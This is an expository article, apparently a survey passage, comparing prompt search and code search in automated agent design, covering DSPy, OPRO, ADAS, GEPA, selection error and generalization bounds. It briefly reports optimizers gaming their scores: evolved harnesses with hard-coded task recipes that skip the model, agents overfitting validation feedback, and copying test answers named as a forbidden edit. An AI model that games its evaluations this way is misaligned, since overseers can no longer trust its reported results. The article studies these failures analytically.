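# Searching over agent code versus searching over prompts in automated agent design

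## What an agent consists of and what an optimizer may change

A language-model agent is a computer program that carries out a task by calling a language model, usually many times, along with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further, which changes its numerical weights, or by leaving the model as it is and changing the program around it. In automated agent design, an optimizer changes the program. An optimizer is a procedure, usually run by another language model, that proposes changes to the agent, tries them on sample tasks and keeps those that score well.

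Researchers have built such optimizers since about 2022. Some rewrite only the text that goes into the model, while others rewrite the program itself. The second group has more freedom, and the practical question is whether the benefits of that freedom outweigh its drawbacks.

The program around the model is called a scaffold, an agentic system or a harness, among other names. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, defines the harness as the prompts, tools, control flow and memory around a model, plus the code that joins them. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, uses a slightly broader definition that adds permission controls and the agent's checks on its own work. Weng compares the harness to an operating system because both hide complicated machinery behind a simple interface.

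### A small agent and its parts

Consider an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia. It writes a search query, retrieves some passages, writes a second query in the light of them, retrieves again, and answers. In simplified Python:

```
QUERY_PROMPT  = "Write a search query that helps answer the question."
ANSWER_PROMPT = "Answer the question using the passages."

def agent(question):
    passages = []
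    for hop in range(2):
        query = model(QUERY_PROMPT, question, passages)
        passages += search(query, k=3)
    return model(ANSWER_PROMPT, question, passages)
```

If the agent is asked which city the director of *Jaws* was born in, its first search should find that Steven Spielberg directed the film, and its second that he was born in Cincinnati. A single search on the original question might well miss his birthplace.

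The model is whatever the function `model` calls. The prompts are the two strings at the top. A developer can add demonstrations to them, which are worked examples, such as a question with the passages from a first search and a good second query. The agent has one tool, `search`. Its control flow is the order of the steps, including the loop that runs exactly twice, and its topology is the pattern of which model calls feed into which others. Its memory is the list `passages`, which carries the results of the first search into the second query and disappears once the agent has answered. Agents built for longer work often keep their memory in files, so that, as Weng notes, the text given to the model doesn't have to include every log.

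The example follows a program that Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, tested on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. DSPy is a framework for writing such programs and tuning their prompts automatically. They also tested a version that retrieves only once. They ran both programs with random question-and-answer pairs as demonstrations, and again with "bootstrapped" demonstrations, which the optimizer collects by running the agent on training questions and saving the steps of runs that ended in a right answer. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

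| Program | GPT-3.5, random pairs | GPT-3.5, bootstrapped | Llama2-13b, random pairs | Llama2-13b, bootstrapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One retrieval | 36.4 | 42.3 | 28.0 | 32.9 |
| Two retrievals | 36.9 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 36.4 |

The GPT-3.5 columns come from 300 development questions and the Llama columns from 1,000 test questions. With GPT-3.5, the second retrieval added half a point under random pairs and more than six points under bootstrapped demonstrations. With Llama, it added a little over three points under either kind of demonstration, so the gains from the program and the demonstrations were additive. This makes it doubtful that the second retrieval helps only when the model has examples of how to use it. Some of the two-retrieval program's advantage may also come from reading more passages, since it reads up to six and the other program reads three by default. Both the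 text and the program affected the score. In this experiment an optimizer chose the demonstrations, but people wrote both programs.

### The loop and the objective

Nearly all the optimizers run the same four-step loop. It starts from a seed, the version of the harness that the user supplies.

1. Propose. The optimizer takes the current harness, often with records of failed runs, and writes a changed version. It might find that the second query often repeats the first, and reword `QUERY_PROMPT` to prevent this.
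2. Run. The changed agent works through a sample of questions.
3. Score. A scoring function compares the answers with the correct ones. Many optimizers also collect error messages and the steps of each run, which hold clues to why an answer was wrong.
4. Keep. The optimizer stores the new version or discards it, and starts again.

Rules for the last step vary. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop in which the optimizer may return to the previous version when the score drops, and at the end it hands over the highest-scoring version. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate that does best on at least one task, even if its average score is mediocre. For example, an agent that is unusually good at questions about dates would survive, and a later proposal could build on its approach.

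The goal of the loop can be put in one line. For a fixed model *M*, choose the harness *H* that maximizes the expected task score:

```
maximize over H in S:   E_x E_t [ V(t, x) ]
subject to:             total cost of evaluations ≤ B
```

*S* is the edit space, the set of harnesses that the optimizer may produce. A task *x* is drawn at random from a population of tasks, *t* is the record of one run of the agent on it, and *V* is the score of that run, between 0 and 1. There are two averages because tasks differ and the same agent can answer the same question differently on two occasions. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues hold the model, the agent's environment and the scoring function fixed, and treat a change to any of them as a change of problem. They report normalized gain, the improvement over the seed divided by the maximum possible improvement. A harness that raises the score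 from 40% to 55% gains 15 of the 60 possible points, a normalized gain of 0.25.

An optimizer cannot compute the expected score exactly, so it has to estimate it from a sample of tasks, and choosing the best of many estimates introduces a bias. Suppose it tries twenty versions of an agent, each correct on half of all possible questions, and scores each on 100 questions. Chance moves a score by about five points in either direction, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 59%, even though no version is better than the others. Researchers therefore use a validation set to choose among candidates and a separate test set to score the chosen one. HarnessOpt-Bench adds a development set, on which the optimizer can inspect individual tasks and complete records of runs. The optimizer receives only the overall score on the validation set and has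 no access to the test set.

Each evaluation costs money because the agent must redo the work. The example agent makes three model calls and two searches per question. The more expensive of Khattab and colleagues' optimization settings uses 10 to 20 trials over 150 to 300 validation examples. At the upper end, the example agent would run 6,000 times and make 18,000 model calls. Short questions are cheap enough to run this many times, and because the runs can go in parallel, the whole process took minutes or tens of minutes. Longer tasks allow far fewer trials. Ursekar and colleagues gave each optimizer eight evaluations in the main experiments of *VeRO*. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) allowed ten rounds of 15 training episodes, with up to 30 steps per episode, for agents that shop on simulated websites and carry out simulated science experiments.

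Noisy scores increase the resources needed for evaluation. When Ursekar and colleagues scored the same candidate twice for HarnessOpt-Bench, the results differed enough that they treat differences in normalized gain below 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the task, as unresolved, even after averaging three attempts at every test case. They argue that the resources needed for a reliable evaluation determine what an optimizer has to be good at. When scoring takes few resources, the optimizer can generate many candidates and select among them by score, but when it takes many, the optimizer has to work out from a few failed runs which change is worth trying.

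### Three nested edit spaces

The remaining term in the objective is *S*, the set of permitted harnesses. Prompt search allows changes only to text given to the model: instructions, demonstrations and descriptions of tools. Restricted code search also allows changes to the program, provided that the result is an arrangement of ready-made building blocks or follows a fixed grammar. Code search allows the optimizer to rewrite the harness program, prompts included. Applied to the example agent, with a block library that contains query writing, retrieval, answering and voting, they come to this:

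| Edit space | A permitted edit | A forbidden edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt search | Reword `QUERY_PROMPT` so that it asks for the fact still missing | Change `range(2)` to `range(3)` |
| Restricted code search | Add a third retrieval, or a voting block that samples five answers and returns the most common | Write a new function that removes duplicate passages, since the library has no such block |
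| Code search | Write that function, and end the loop when a query brings back nothing new | Replace *M* with a stronger model, or copy the test answers into the program |

No optimizer may make the edits in the last row, because they raise the score by changing the problem. In *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues therefore limit even code search to a subset of Python programs, with rules on which models, interfaces and files an agent may use, and enforce those rules in software.

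Jiang and colleagues sort earlier work into much the same three levels, which they call prompt-level, architecture-level and full-code. The search spaces are nested only if the wording inside the building blocks stays editable, in which case the other two kinds of search can produce any agent that prompt search can. A search that rearranged blocks with frozen prompts could add a third retrieval but could not reword the query instruction, so its space would overlap with that of prompt search without containing it.

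Actual systems also cross the boundaries between these spaces. The number of passages per search, `k=3`, is neither text for the model nor really program structure, and one variant of the optimizer in *VeRO* is allowed to edit only such parameters, prompts and tool descriptions. DSPy counts as prompt search because it tunes instructions and demonstrations inside a program that a person wrote. But Khattab and colleagues also describe a stage that does a small amount of restricted code search, since it changes control flow by running several tuned copies of a program in parallel and taking a majority vote. DSPy can also fine-tune the model, which falls outside all three spaces because *M* is no longer fixed.

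Prompt search drew wide interest before code search did. DSPy dates from October 2023 and succeeded Demonstrate–Search–Predict, which members of the same group had published in 2022. OPRO, also from 2023, has a model propose new instructions after reading earlier ones and their scores. The best-known early systems that write agent programs are ADAS, which has a model program new agents in code, and AFlow, which searches over workflows whose steps are model calls. Both had conference papers in 2025. Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent edits the whole harness, followed in 2026. Weng describes a progression in what researchers optimize, from instructions through structured context and workflows to harness code and finally the optimizer's own code. This order is only roughly chronological, since the Self-Taught Optimizer, which she also covers, was already rewriting its own improvement program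 in 2023.

### Edit space and search algorithm

An edit space is the set of harnesses an optimizer may produce. The optimizer looks for a good harness in that set using a search algorithm, which determines which version to build on, what information goes into the next proposal, and which candidates to keep. Discussions of agent design often conflate the edit space with the search algorithm because each well-known system combines one of each.

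*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) presents a Python library in which the same optimizer can change either prompts or code. The user marks parts of a program as trainable, and these can be the text of a string or the source code of a function. An optimizer called OptoPrime then receives a record of what the program computed and feedback on the output, and proposes new values for the marked parts. Marking `QUERY_PROMPT` in the example agent would make this prompt search, and marking the function `agent` would make it code search. Cheng and colleagues applied OptoPrime unchanged to prompts and to the design of robot controllers. In their introductory example, an agent for the game Battleship starts with two nearly empty functions, one to analyse the board and one to pick a target, and OptoPrime fills in the code of both.

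GEPA, which began mainly as a prompt optimizer, has made the same move. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal and colleagues extended its search to any text that a program can score, including an agent's complete source code. They describe ADAS and AFlow as special cases of their system. This is a fair description of the interface, since all three take agent code and a scoring function. It is less convincing as a description of the search, because AFlow explores a tree of workflows and ADAS feeds a growing archive of agents back to the model that writes new ones.

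Extending the method to code also required some changes to the algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues added a step that repairs malformed code and failed imports before evaluation. A program with a syntax error produces no answer, unlike a clumsily worded prompt, so without this step many candidates would fail for reasons unrelated to their design. The two choices are still separate, but a method tuned for one edit space may need changes before it works well in another.

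It is easy to confuse what an optimizer can change with what people usually use it to change, as published descriptions of TextGrad show. TextGrad passes written criticism backwards through a chain of model calls. Agrawal and colleagues list it as a prompt-only method. In *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues likewise say that TextGrad restricts changes to prompts, tool descriptions and similar text, but in HarnessOpt-Bench largely the same team describe it as an optimizer of arbitrary text components. The first two descriptions fit the way people commonly use TextGrad on agents, and the third fits the algorithm, which needs only a piece of text and criticism of it.

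The confusion matters when someone compares results. If ADAS beats DSPy on some benchmark, the cause could be the wider edit space, the search algorithm, or a stronger model writing the proposals. Ursekar and colleagues make a similar criticism in HarnessOpt-Bench: researchers test each method with its own target agent, seed, budget and scoring protocol, so the published scores mix the effects of all of them. *VeRO* contains one remedy. They ran GEPA on exactly the components that their own prompts-and-parameters variant could change, with the same model writing the proposals, so a difference in score between the two cannot come from the edit space.

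## What each search can reach in principle

An optimizer that edits only prompts can affect an agent's run only by changing the text the model writes. Anything that happens regardless of that text is therefore the same under every prompt. In the example agent, the line `for hop in range(2)` runs the search exactly twice, whatever queries the model produces, so no wording of `QUERY_PROMPT` or `ANSWER_PROMPT` can change the number of searches.

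Suppose a user asks which river flows through the city where the director of *Jaws* was born. The question about his birthplace needed two linked articles, and this one also needs a third, on Cincinnati, which names the Ohio River. The agent finds the film's article with its first search and Spielberg's with its second. The loop then ends, so the model has to answer without the article on Cincinnati. An optimizer with access to the code can change `range(2)` to `range(3)` so that the agent also looks up the city.

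Changing the prompt can't add other abilities either, for the same reason. It can't make the program use a calculator, because the program never calls one. It can't make the program sample five answers separately and return the most common, a method called self-consistency, because the program requests only one final answer. It also can't carry a fact over to the next question, because the program discards `passages` when it finishes.

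A good prompt can sometimes make up for what is missing. The model probably knows who directed *Jaws*, and `QUERY_PROMPT` could tell it to search only for facts it doesn't know. Two searches would then be enough, one for Spielberg's birthplace and one for Cincinnati. This fails for an obscure film or a company's internal records, where the model can learn each name only from the previous document. A prompt can also imitate a vote by asking for five answers in one reply. But the model generates each answer from text that includes the earlier ones, so the five are not independent, and a mistake in the first is likely to recur.

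### Programs that leave choices to the model

The argument covers only what the program fixes in advance. The example agent fixes nearly everything, and many agents fix much less:

```
def agent(question):
    notes = []
    for step in range(10):
        action = model(PROMPT, question, notes)
        if action.name == "answer":
            return action.text
        notes += run_tool(action)
    return "no answer"
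```

At each step, up to a limit of ten, the model either picks a tool or gives its answer. If `PROMPT` tells it to keep searching until it has confirmed every link in the chain, it can stop after three searches or continue to nine, leaving the tenth step for the answer. It can't make twelve searches, even if the question needs them. Code search can raise the limit unless the benchmark sets it, as with the 30 steps per episode that Jiang and colleagues allowed.

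A code interpreter greatly extends what prompt search can reach. If the agent can run Python, the prompt can describe a procedure that the harness lacks, or include its source code, and tell the model to run it. The agent can then do arithmetic or remove duplicate passages without any change to the harness. It can also hold a vote if the interpreter can call the model, run extra searches if the interpreter can call the search function, and remember facts between questions if the interpreter can write files that outlast the run. An interpreter without these connections adds only computation.

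Even then, prompt search cannot change the limit on steps or control what text the harness puts into each model call. If the harness deletes old search results to save space, no instruction can bring them back. A prompt can at best tell the model to take notes before the deletion. Prompt search also cannot change permissions, because the harness or the system it runs on determines which files, websites and tools the agent may use. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits only a written skill document, made little progress on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a missing component, since SkillOpt could not add the explicit memory that they think the tasks require.

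Prompts also cannot guarantee that a step takes place. Code that checks every answer before the agent returns it will run every time, but a model instructed to check its answers may sometimes fail to do so. If the model follows an instruction 95% of the time and the task calls for it at 20 independent points, it will follow it at all 20 in only about 36% of runs. This is a strong reason to use code when skipping the step once would ruin the run, though it may not matter much when the step only helps on average.

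### Turing completeness of prompts

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Several papers prove that prompted language models are Turing complete. Whether these proofs show that prompts can do as much as code depends on what they assume about the system around the model.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, begins with a limitation. A deterministic model that reads a bounded amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so it cannot run every algorithm. He then adds a short loop and a dictionary of named strings. In each cycle the loop:

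1. fetches the next prompt from a dictionary entry called `op`;
2. fills in stored values and calls the model;
3. extracts assignments such as `x = "1"` from the reply and saves them, including a new value for `op`.

The loop stops when `op` contains the word `halt`. With suitable prompts in the dictionary, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program written on its tape. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so Schuurmans could prove the simulation correct by checking the model's replies to a finite list of prompts. He kept the surrounding code simple so that the loop could not be universal without the model.

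This is the most favourable case for prompt search, because new prompts alone can make an unchanged harness compute anything computable. But somebody first had to write that harness with an open-ended loop and a memory, and the two-retrieval agent has neither.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, do without the external memory. They prove that a single finite transformer Γ exists (the transformer is the standard design for language models) such that every computable function φ has a prompt π_φ with

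```
readout( generate_Γ( π_φ · tokenize(x) ) ) = φ(x)    for every input x
```

The functions `tokenize` and `readout` only translate the input and output. The prompt is a program in a small language, with instructions to move along two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction, or halt. The transformer records each instruction in its chain of thought as it executes it, and reconstructs the contents of the tapes from this record. A computation that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine takes on the order of *t* log *t* steps in the chain of thought.

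Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer by hand to execute their language, which has an alphabet of 23 tokens. It uses exact arithmetic and "hardmax" attention, which puts all its weight on the best-matching positions in the text, and it can generate as many tokens as the computation requires. The theorem shows what some transformer could do with the right prompt, but not whether a commercial model could do the same.

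Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, come closer to a real product. They wrote one system prompt under which gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applies each of 2,027 rules that together simulate a universal Turing machine. Both the text and the number of steps can grow without limit. They also extended the usual way of generating text. The model reads a window that moves along a long string one symbol at a time, and each output goes to the far end of the string. An ordinary agent harness does not call a model this way, so a developer would have to change the code to use the construction.

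Even if all these assumptions hold, Turing completeness would not give the example agent a third search. The theorems cover functions whose value φ(*x*) can be computed from the prompt and *x* alone, and the article on Cincinnati is in neither. Computation can replace a missing calculator or a missing check, but it can't supply a document that the agent has no way to fetch.

Prompts are also limited in what they can make a model compute. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study ordinary text prompts for a transformer with fixed weights. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with low error if prompt length grows at most polynomially with answer length. Their proof uses a pair of questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, because the question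 makes up a smaller share of the text. Very short prompts can't produce some long answers either, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers.

Yu and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, which relies on a specially constructed transformer. The definitions also differ. Yu and colleagues use standard softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position, and score the model's whole output against the correct answer, which leaves no room for intermediate steps. Their results describe worst cases and extreme lengths, and are little help in predicting whether a 300-word instruction will work on a given task.

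### Containing a good agent and finding it

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, the paper that introduced ADAS, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) argue for searching over code. Most programming languages are Turing complete, so a search over programs can in theory discover any agent, with any combination of prompts, tools and workflow. They also give practical reasons: people can read and debug code, an optimizer can build on existing open-source software, and language models already write code well. A model would have fewer training examples of a notation invented for the purpose, such as a custom graph format.

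Searching over code cannot reach literally "any agent", because a Python program can use only the services its environment makes available and cannot alter the fixed model. Turing completeness is also a weak reason to prefer code, since the prompts in Schuurmans's loop have it too. How easily each space expresses a useful change matters more. In the example program, changing one character adds a third search. A prompt can add this search only if the seed already has a flexible loop or an interpreter and the model follows the instruction on every run. A model that proposes edits is more likely to write a short, familiar change than a long, unusual one, so the search is more likely to find a good design if the edit space can express it simply.

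An edit space can contain a good design that the search never tries. Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and a typical run in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) evaluates roughly 60 harnesses. If each proposal had an independent 1% chance of containing a particular good design, the chance of trying that design at least once would be 22% with 25 proposals and 45% with 60. Real proposals are not independent. An optimizer that learns from failed runs can improve its chances, but it can also keep producing variations on an early success. Hu and colleagues say a search algorithm should avoid this second problem, getting stuck in a local optimum.

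More freedom can also lower the chance that any one proposal is useful. If an agent fails because of an ambiguous instruction, a prompt optimizer can do little but rewrite instructions, while a code optimizer may spend half its budget on new control flow.

Prompt search is also hard in general. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of bounded length can bring the error below a given level is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Code search has the same difficulty because it can edit prompts too. A language model may still guess good prompts for ordinary tasks, but an optimizer may not find the best prompt even when that prompt is in its edit space.

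### Selection error

An optimizer that has written a good agent must still identify it from noisy scores. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on optimizing agent harnesses, separates this selection error from the failure to propose a good harness. If every validation score is within *a* of the true value, the harness with the best score is at most 2*a* worse than the best one tested, because the best harness may score *a* too low while another scores *a* too high. With errors of up to five points, the optimizer could pick a harness that is ten points worse than one it has already tested.

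As in the earlier example of twenty equally good agents, selection also inflates the winner's score. To calculate by how much, take thirty candidates, each with a true accuracy of 0.60, and score each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in one score, is

```
sqrt(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.049
```

On average, the largest of thirty independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore appears to score about

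```
0.60 + 2.04 × 0.049 ≈ 0.70
```

On new tasks, the best of the thirty candidates would fall back to 0.60. The inflation in the top score grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ten candidates would give a top score of about 0.68, and a hundred would give about 0.72. Testing each candidate on more tasks reduces the inflation, so with 400 tasks per candidate, the best of thirty would appear to score 0.65.

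Real candidates are not all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the other part. When the optimizer uses fresh tasks for selection, the expected overstatement is

```
(1 − h²) × σ × κ
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is a factor that equals 2.04 for thirty candidates, and *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the thirty candidates average 0.60 and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, about the same as that of the noise. Then σ is about 0.07 and *h*² is one half. The winner's measured score is about 0.74 and its true accuracy is about 0.67. The score is seven points too high, but the winner is still seven points better than the average candidate.

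A rule that accepts any change with a higher score can do worse when most changes are harmful. The same paper analyzes a single change that lowers the true score by five points, where the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of five points. The rule accepts this change about one time in six. When it does, the measured effect is 7.6 points too high on average, so the five-point loss looks like a gain of 2.6 points.

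These calculations treat the errors of different candidates as independent. Optimizers often score all candidates on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all thirty scores rise together, and this doesn't change which candidate is highest or how far it stands above the others. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates inflates the winner's lead. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the expected excess becomes

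```
2.04 × 0.049 × sqrt(1 − ρ)
```

Thirty agents whose prompts differ by a few words will tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their results have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the best agent would appear to score a little under 0.65 instead of 0.70. Thirty very different programs might have a correlation of 0.3, and the best would then appear to score about 0.68. With the same number of candidates and tasks, code search could therefore suffer more selection error than prompt search, although its more varied candidates also offer more real differences to select from. Using the same tasks for every candidate does not correct the overall level of the scores. If the 100 tasks are unusually easy, every score will be too high, and this can be detected only by testing on new tasks.

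Measured selection effects can be much smaller than the theoretical limits. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines automated machine learning, in which software searches over conventional prediction models. Across 58 datasets, it compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that validation data would have picked. The difference averaged 0.11 accuracy points for two candidates and 0.27 for eighty. A standard bound, σ√(2 ln *K*) for *K* candidates, came to 1.30 points. Part of this gap arises because the bound measures the distance from an average candidate, while the experiment measured the distance from the candidate picked using validation data.

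### Do longer programs overfit more?

An optimizer can overfit when it writes new candidates in response to earlier scores, as well as when it selects among finished ones. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an extreme case from a search that designed an evaluation method rather than an agent. A coding agent wrote 34 programs that predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had data from six models, and its only feedback was the validation error. That error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, unseen model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The coding agent had fitted its programs to the six models without improving their predictions for a new one.

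A program has more room for this kind of fitting than a short prompt does. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are *V*^*L* possible texts of length *L*, and the more texts there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the validation tasks by luck. Yu and colleagues turn this idea into a bound for prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between performance on *N* sampled tasks and on the whole population is at most

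```
( sqrt(8 L ln(V+1)) + sqrt(0.5 ln(1/δ)) ) / sqrt(N)
```

for every prompt of up to *L* tokens. They also prove that the dependence on length is unavoidable in the worst case: for some transformers and task populations, a long enough prompt can fit the sample and fail almost everywhere else.

The bound is far too pessimistic to be useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap below ten points requires more than 900,000 tasks. The counting argument applies to any text, and a 2,000-token program would require about twenty times as many. Optimizers work with tens or hundreds of tasks, so the bound guarantees nothing for either kind of search.

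PAC-Bayes bounds replace the length of a text with its improbability. Before looking at the tasks, one chooses a prior, which assigns a probability *P*(*h*) to each possible text *h*. For one chosen text and *m* tasks, a standard version is

```
true error ≤ measured error + sqrt( (−ln P(h) + ln(m/δ)) / (2m) )
```

A long text can still have a tight bound if the prior gives that text a high probability. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applied bounds of this type to prompts for image classifiers, with a language model as the prior. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that these bounds were often within a few percentage points of the true error when data were plentiful, but gave no useful guarantee with little data.

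Madras and colleagues optimized prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and obtained better bounds for small samples by giving the prior a short description of the task. The last column below shows every bound adjusted to a sample of 160 examples.

| Prompt | Log-probability | Training error | Test error | Bound on error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten question | −26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
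| "Is this hate speech?", optimized for the bound | −17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
| Long definition of hate speech, optimized for accuracy | −83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |

The long definition had the lowest training error, but its test error was more than five points higher. The short question did better on the test data than on the training data. The theory predicts this pattern, though the evidence is one dataset and a three-point difference in test error. Even the best bound is about four times the actual error.

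By this reasoning, the number of lines in a harness is a poor guide to overfitting. A loop that retries a failed search is longer than a one-sentence prompt, but thousands of existing programs contain almost the same lines, so a coding model would assign most of it high probability. A table of memorized answers is also long, but it is improbable. The prior has to be fixed before the optimizer is given the tasks, because code that a model rates as probable after reading fifty failed runs may be probable only because it fits those runs.

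Lee and colleagues argue informally that programs act as a natural regularizer in code search, limiting overfitting because coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms and avoid brittle, hard-coded solutions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) partly supports this claim with evidence from agents that do machine-learning research, whose successful strategies mostly had low complexity. But when the experimenters gave the agents access to individual validation examples and pressed them to maximize the validation score, the agents found strategies that did not work without those examples. Overfitting may therefore depend more on what the optimizer has access to, and how strongly its instructions emphasize the score, than on whether it writes prompts or code.

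*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives stronger evidence against the claim. It analyzed harnesses that automated search had evolved for ALFWorld and attributed an average of 89% of their gain to overfitting. Some harnesses contained hard-coded recipes for the tasks, and the most extreme no longer called the language model. They still scored almost perfectly on the test set, even though the researchers had kept several task types out of the search. Generalization bounds cannot detect this overfitting, because they compare performance on sampled tasks with performance on other tasks from the same population, and the recipes worked on both.

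## Prompt and demonstration optimizers: methods and published results

Prompt optimizers all edit the same kind of text, so they differ mainly in how they use the runs they have already made. Suppose the two-retrieval agent is asked where the director of *Jaws* was born. Its first search finds the film's article, which names Steven Spielberg. The agent then searches for "Jaws director birthplace", gets the same article and answers wrongly. Anyone reading the record of this run can see that the second query should have named Spielberg. DSPy would discard the record and use only successful runs. OPRO would use only the failure's effect on the average score. TextGrad and GEPA would have a model read the record and work out what to change.

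The results for DSPy, OPRO, MIPRO and TextGrad date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the models used, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the size of the gains.

### Demonstrations from successful runs

A DSPy program declares what each model call receives and returns, and leaves out the wording of the prompt. The line `"context, question -> search_query"` is a complete declaration, which DSPy expands into an instruction. The developer puts the declaration in a module and joins modules with ordinary Python. The module `ChainOfThought`, for example, has the model write out its reasoning before the search query. Every module also holds a list of demonstrations, which starts empty. The optimizer fills it by bootstrapping:

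1. Run the whole program on training questions and keep the runs that end in a right answer.
2. Save each module's input and output from these runs as a possible demonstration for that module.
3. Assemble several random sets of these demonstrations, test the program with each set on validation questions, and keep the best set.

This gives the optimizer examples of good second queries without anyone labelling them. The filter is imperfect because a model may answer correctly from memory after a useless search, and the useless query then becomes a demonstration.

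On HotPotQA, Khattab and colleagues also measured how often a program retrieved both articles that a question needs. The one-retrieval program with GPT-3.5 did so for 36.0% of questions, whether its demonstrations were random or bootstrapped. It sends the original question to the search engine, so the prompt cannot affect which articles are retrieved. In the two-retrieval program, where the model writes the queries, bootstrapping raised the figure from 38.3% to 47.0%.

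A second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-3.5. The first three columns of figures come from 300 development questions and the last from about 1,300 test questions.

| Program | No demonstrations | Random pairs | Bootstrapped | Bootstrapped, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call, answer only | 24.0 | 33.1 | 64.7 | 61.7 |
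| One call, reasoning then answer | 50.0 | 63.0 | 80.3 | 72.9 |
| Five reasoned attempts, then a comparison | 65.0 | 71.7 | 83.0 | 76.0 |

After two rounds of bootstrapping, the simplest program did as well as the untuned program that compares five attempts. Khattab and colleagues found that this was because the model had learned from the saved demonstrations to reason inside the answer field, so the prompt supplied a reasoning step that the program lacked. The model could reason there because the scoring function uses only the last number in the answer. After tuning, the better programs still scored 11 to 14 points higher on the test set.

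Scores were lower on the test questions than on the development questions, probably mostly because the test questions were harder. The optimizer used the development questions to choose its demonstrations, which may explain some of its drop. But the score also fell, from 78.6% to 72.4%, when the experimenters randomly picked demonstrations with human-written reasoning.

### Instructions from past scores

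*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which searches only for a better instruction, whereas DSPy's early optimizers left instructions unchanged. At each step, OPRO gives a model a list of the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with three example problems. It asks the model eight times for a new instruction that would score higher. It then scores the eight new instructions on training problems and updates the list.

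If this procedure were applied to the failed *Jaws* run, the model might see that the current `QUERY_PROMPT` scores 61 and that an earlier one scored 63. It would have to guess why one wording is better, because it never reads the agent's queries.

OPRO found instructions that outscored handwritten ones on the models of the time. With Google's PaLM 2-L answering GSM8K problems, the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the test set, while OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with a second model, text-bison. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues report the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, which favours OPRO. But chance moves a score on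 1,319 test problems by only about one point, so this selection can hardly account for an eight-point gain. The GSM8K gain was smaller with text-bison, where OPRO's best instruction scored 68.5%, against 65.6% for the best handwritten one.

OPRO's experiments also showed that accuracy can change unpredictably with wording. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. This unpredictability means that a search guided only by scores needs many trials. By default, OPRO runs for 200 steps and generates eight instructions at each step. Scoring them all on about 260 training problems takes more than 400,000 model calls. Good instructions often appeared much sooner, however. "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% on the training problems at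 the sixth step.

### Choosing instructions and demonstrations together

OPRO tunes one instruction for one model call. The two-retrieval agent has two prompts, and a low score doesn't reveal which of them is at fault. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit assignment problem. Their optimizer, MIPRO, handles it by first writing a menu of options for every module and then searching for the best combination:

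1. Collect several sets of demonstrations for each module from successful runs, as DSPy does.
2. Have a model write several instructions for each module, after reading a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and some of the demonstrations.
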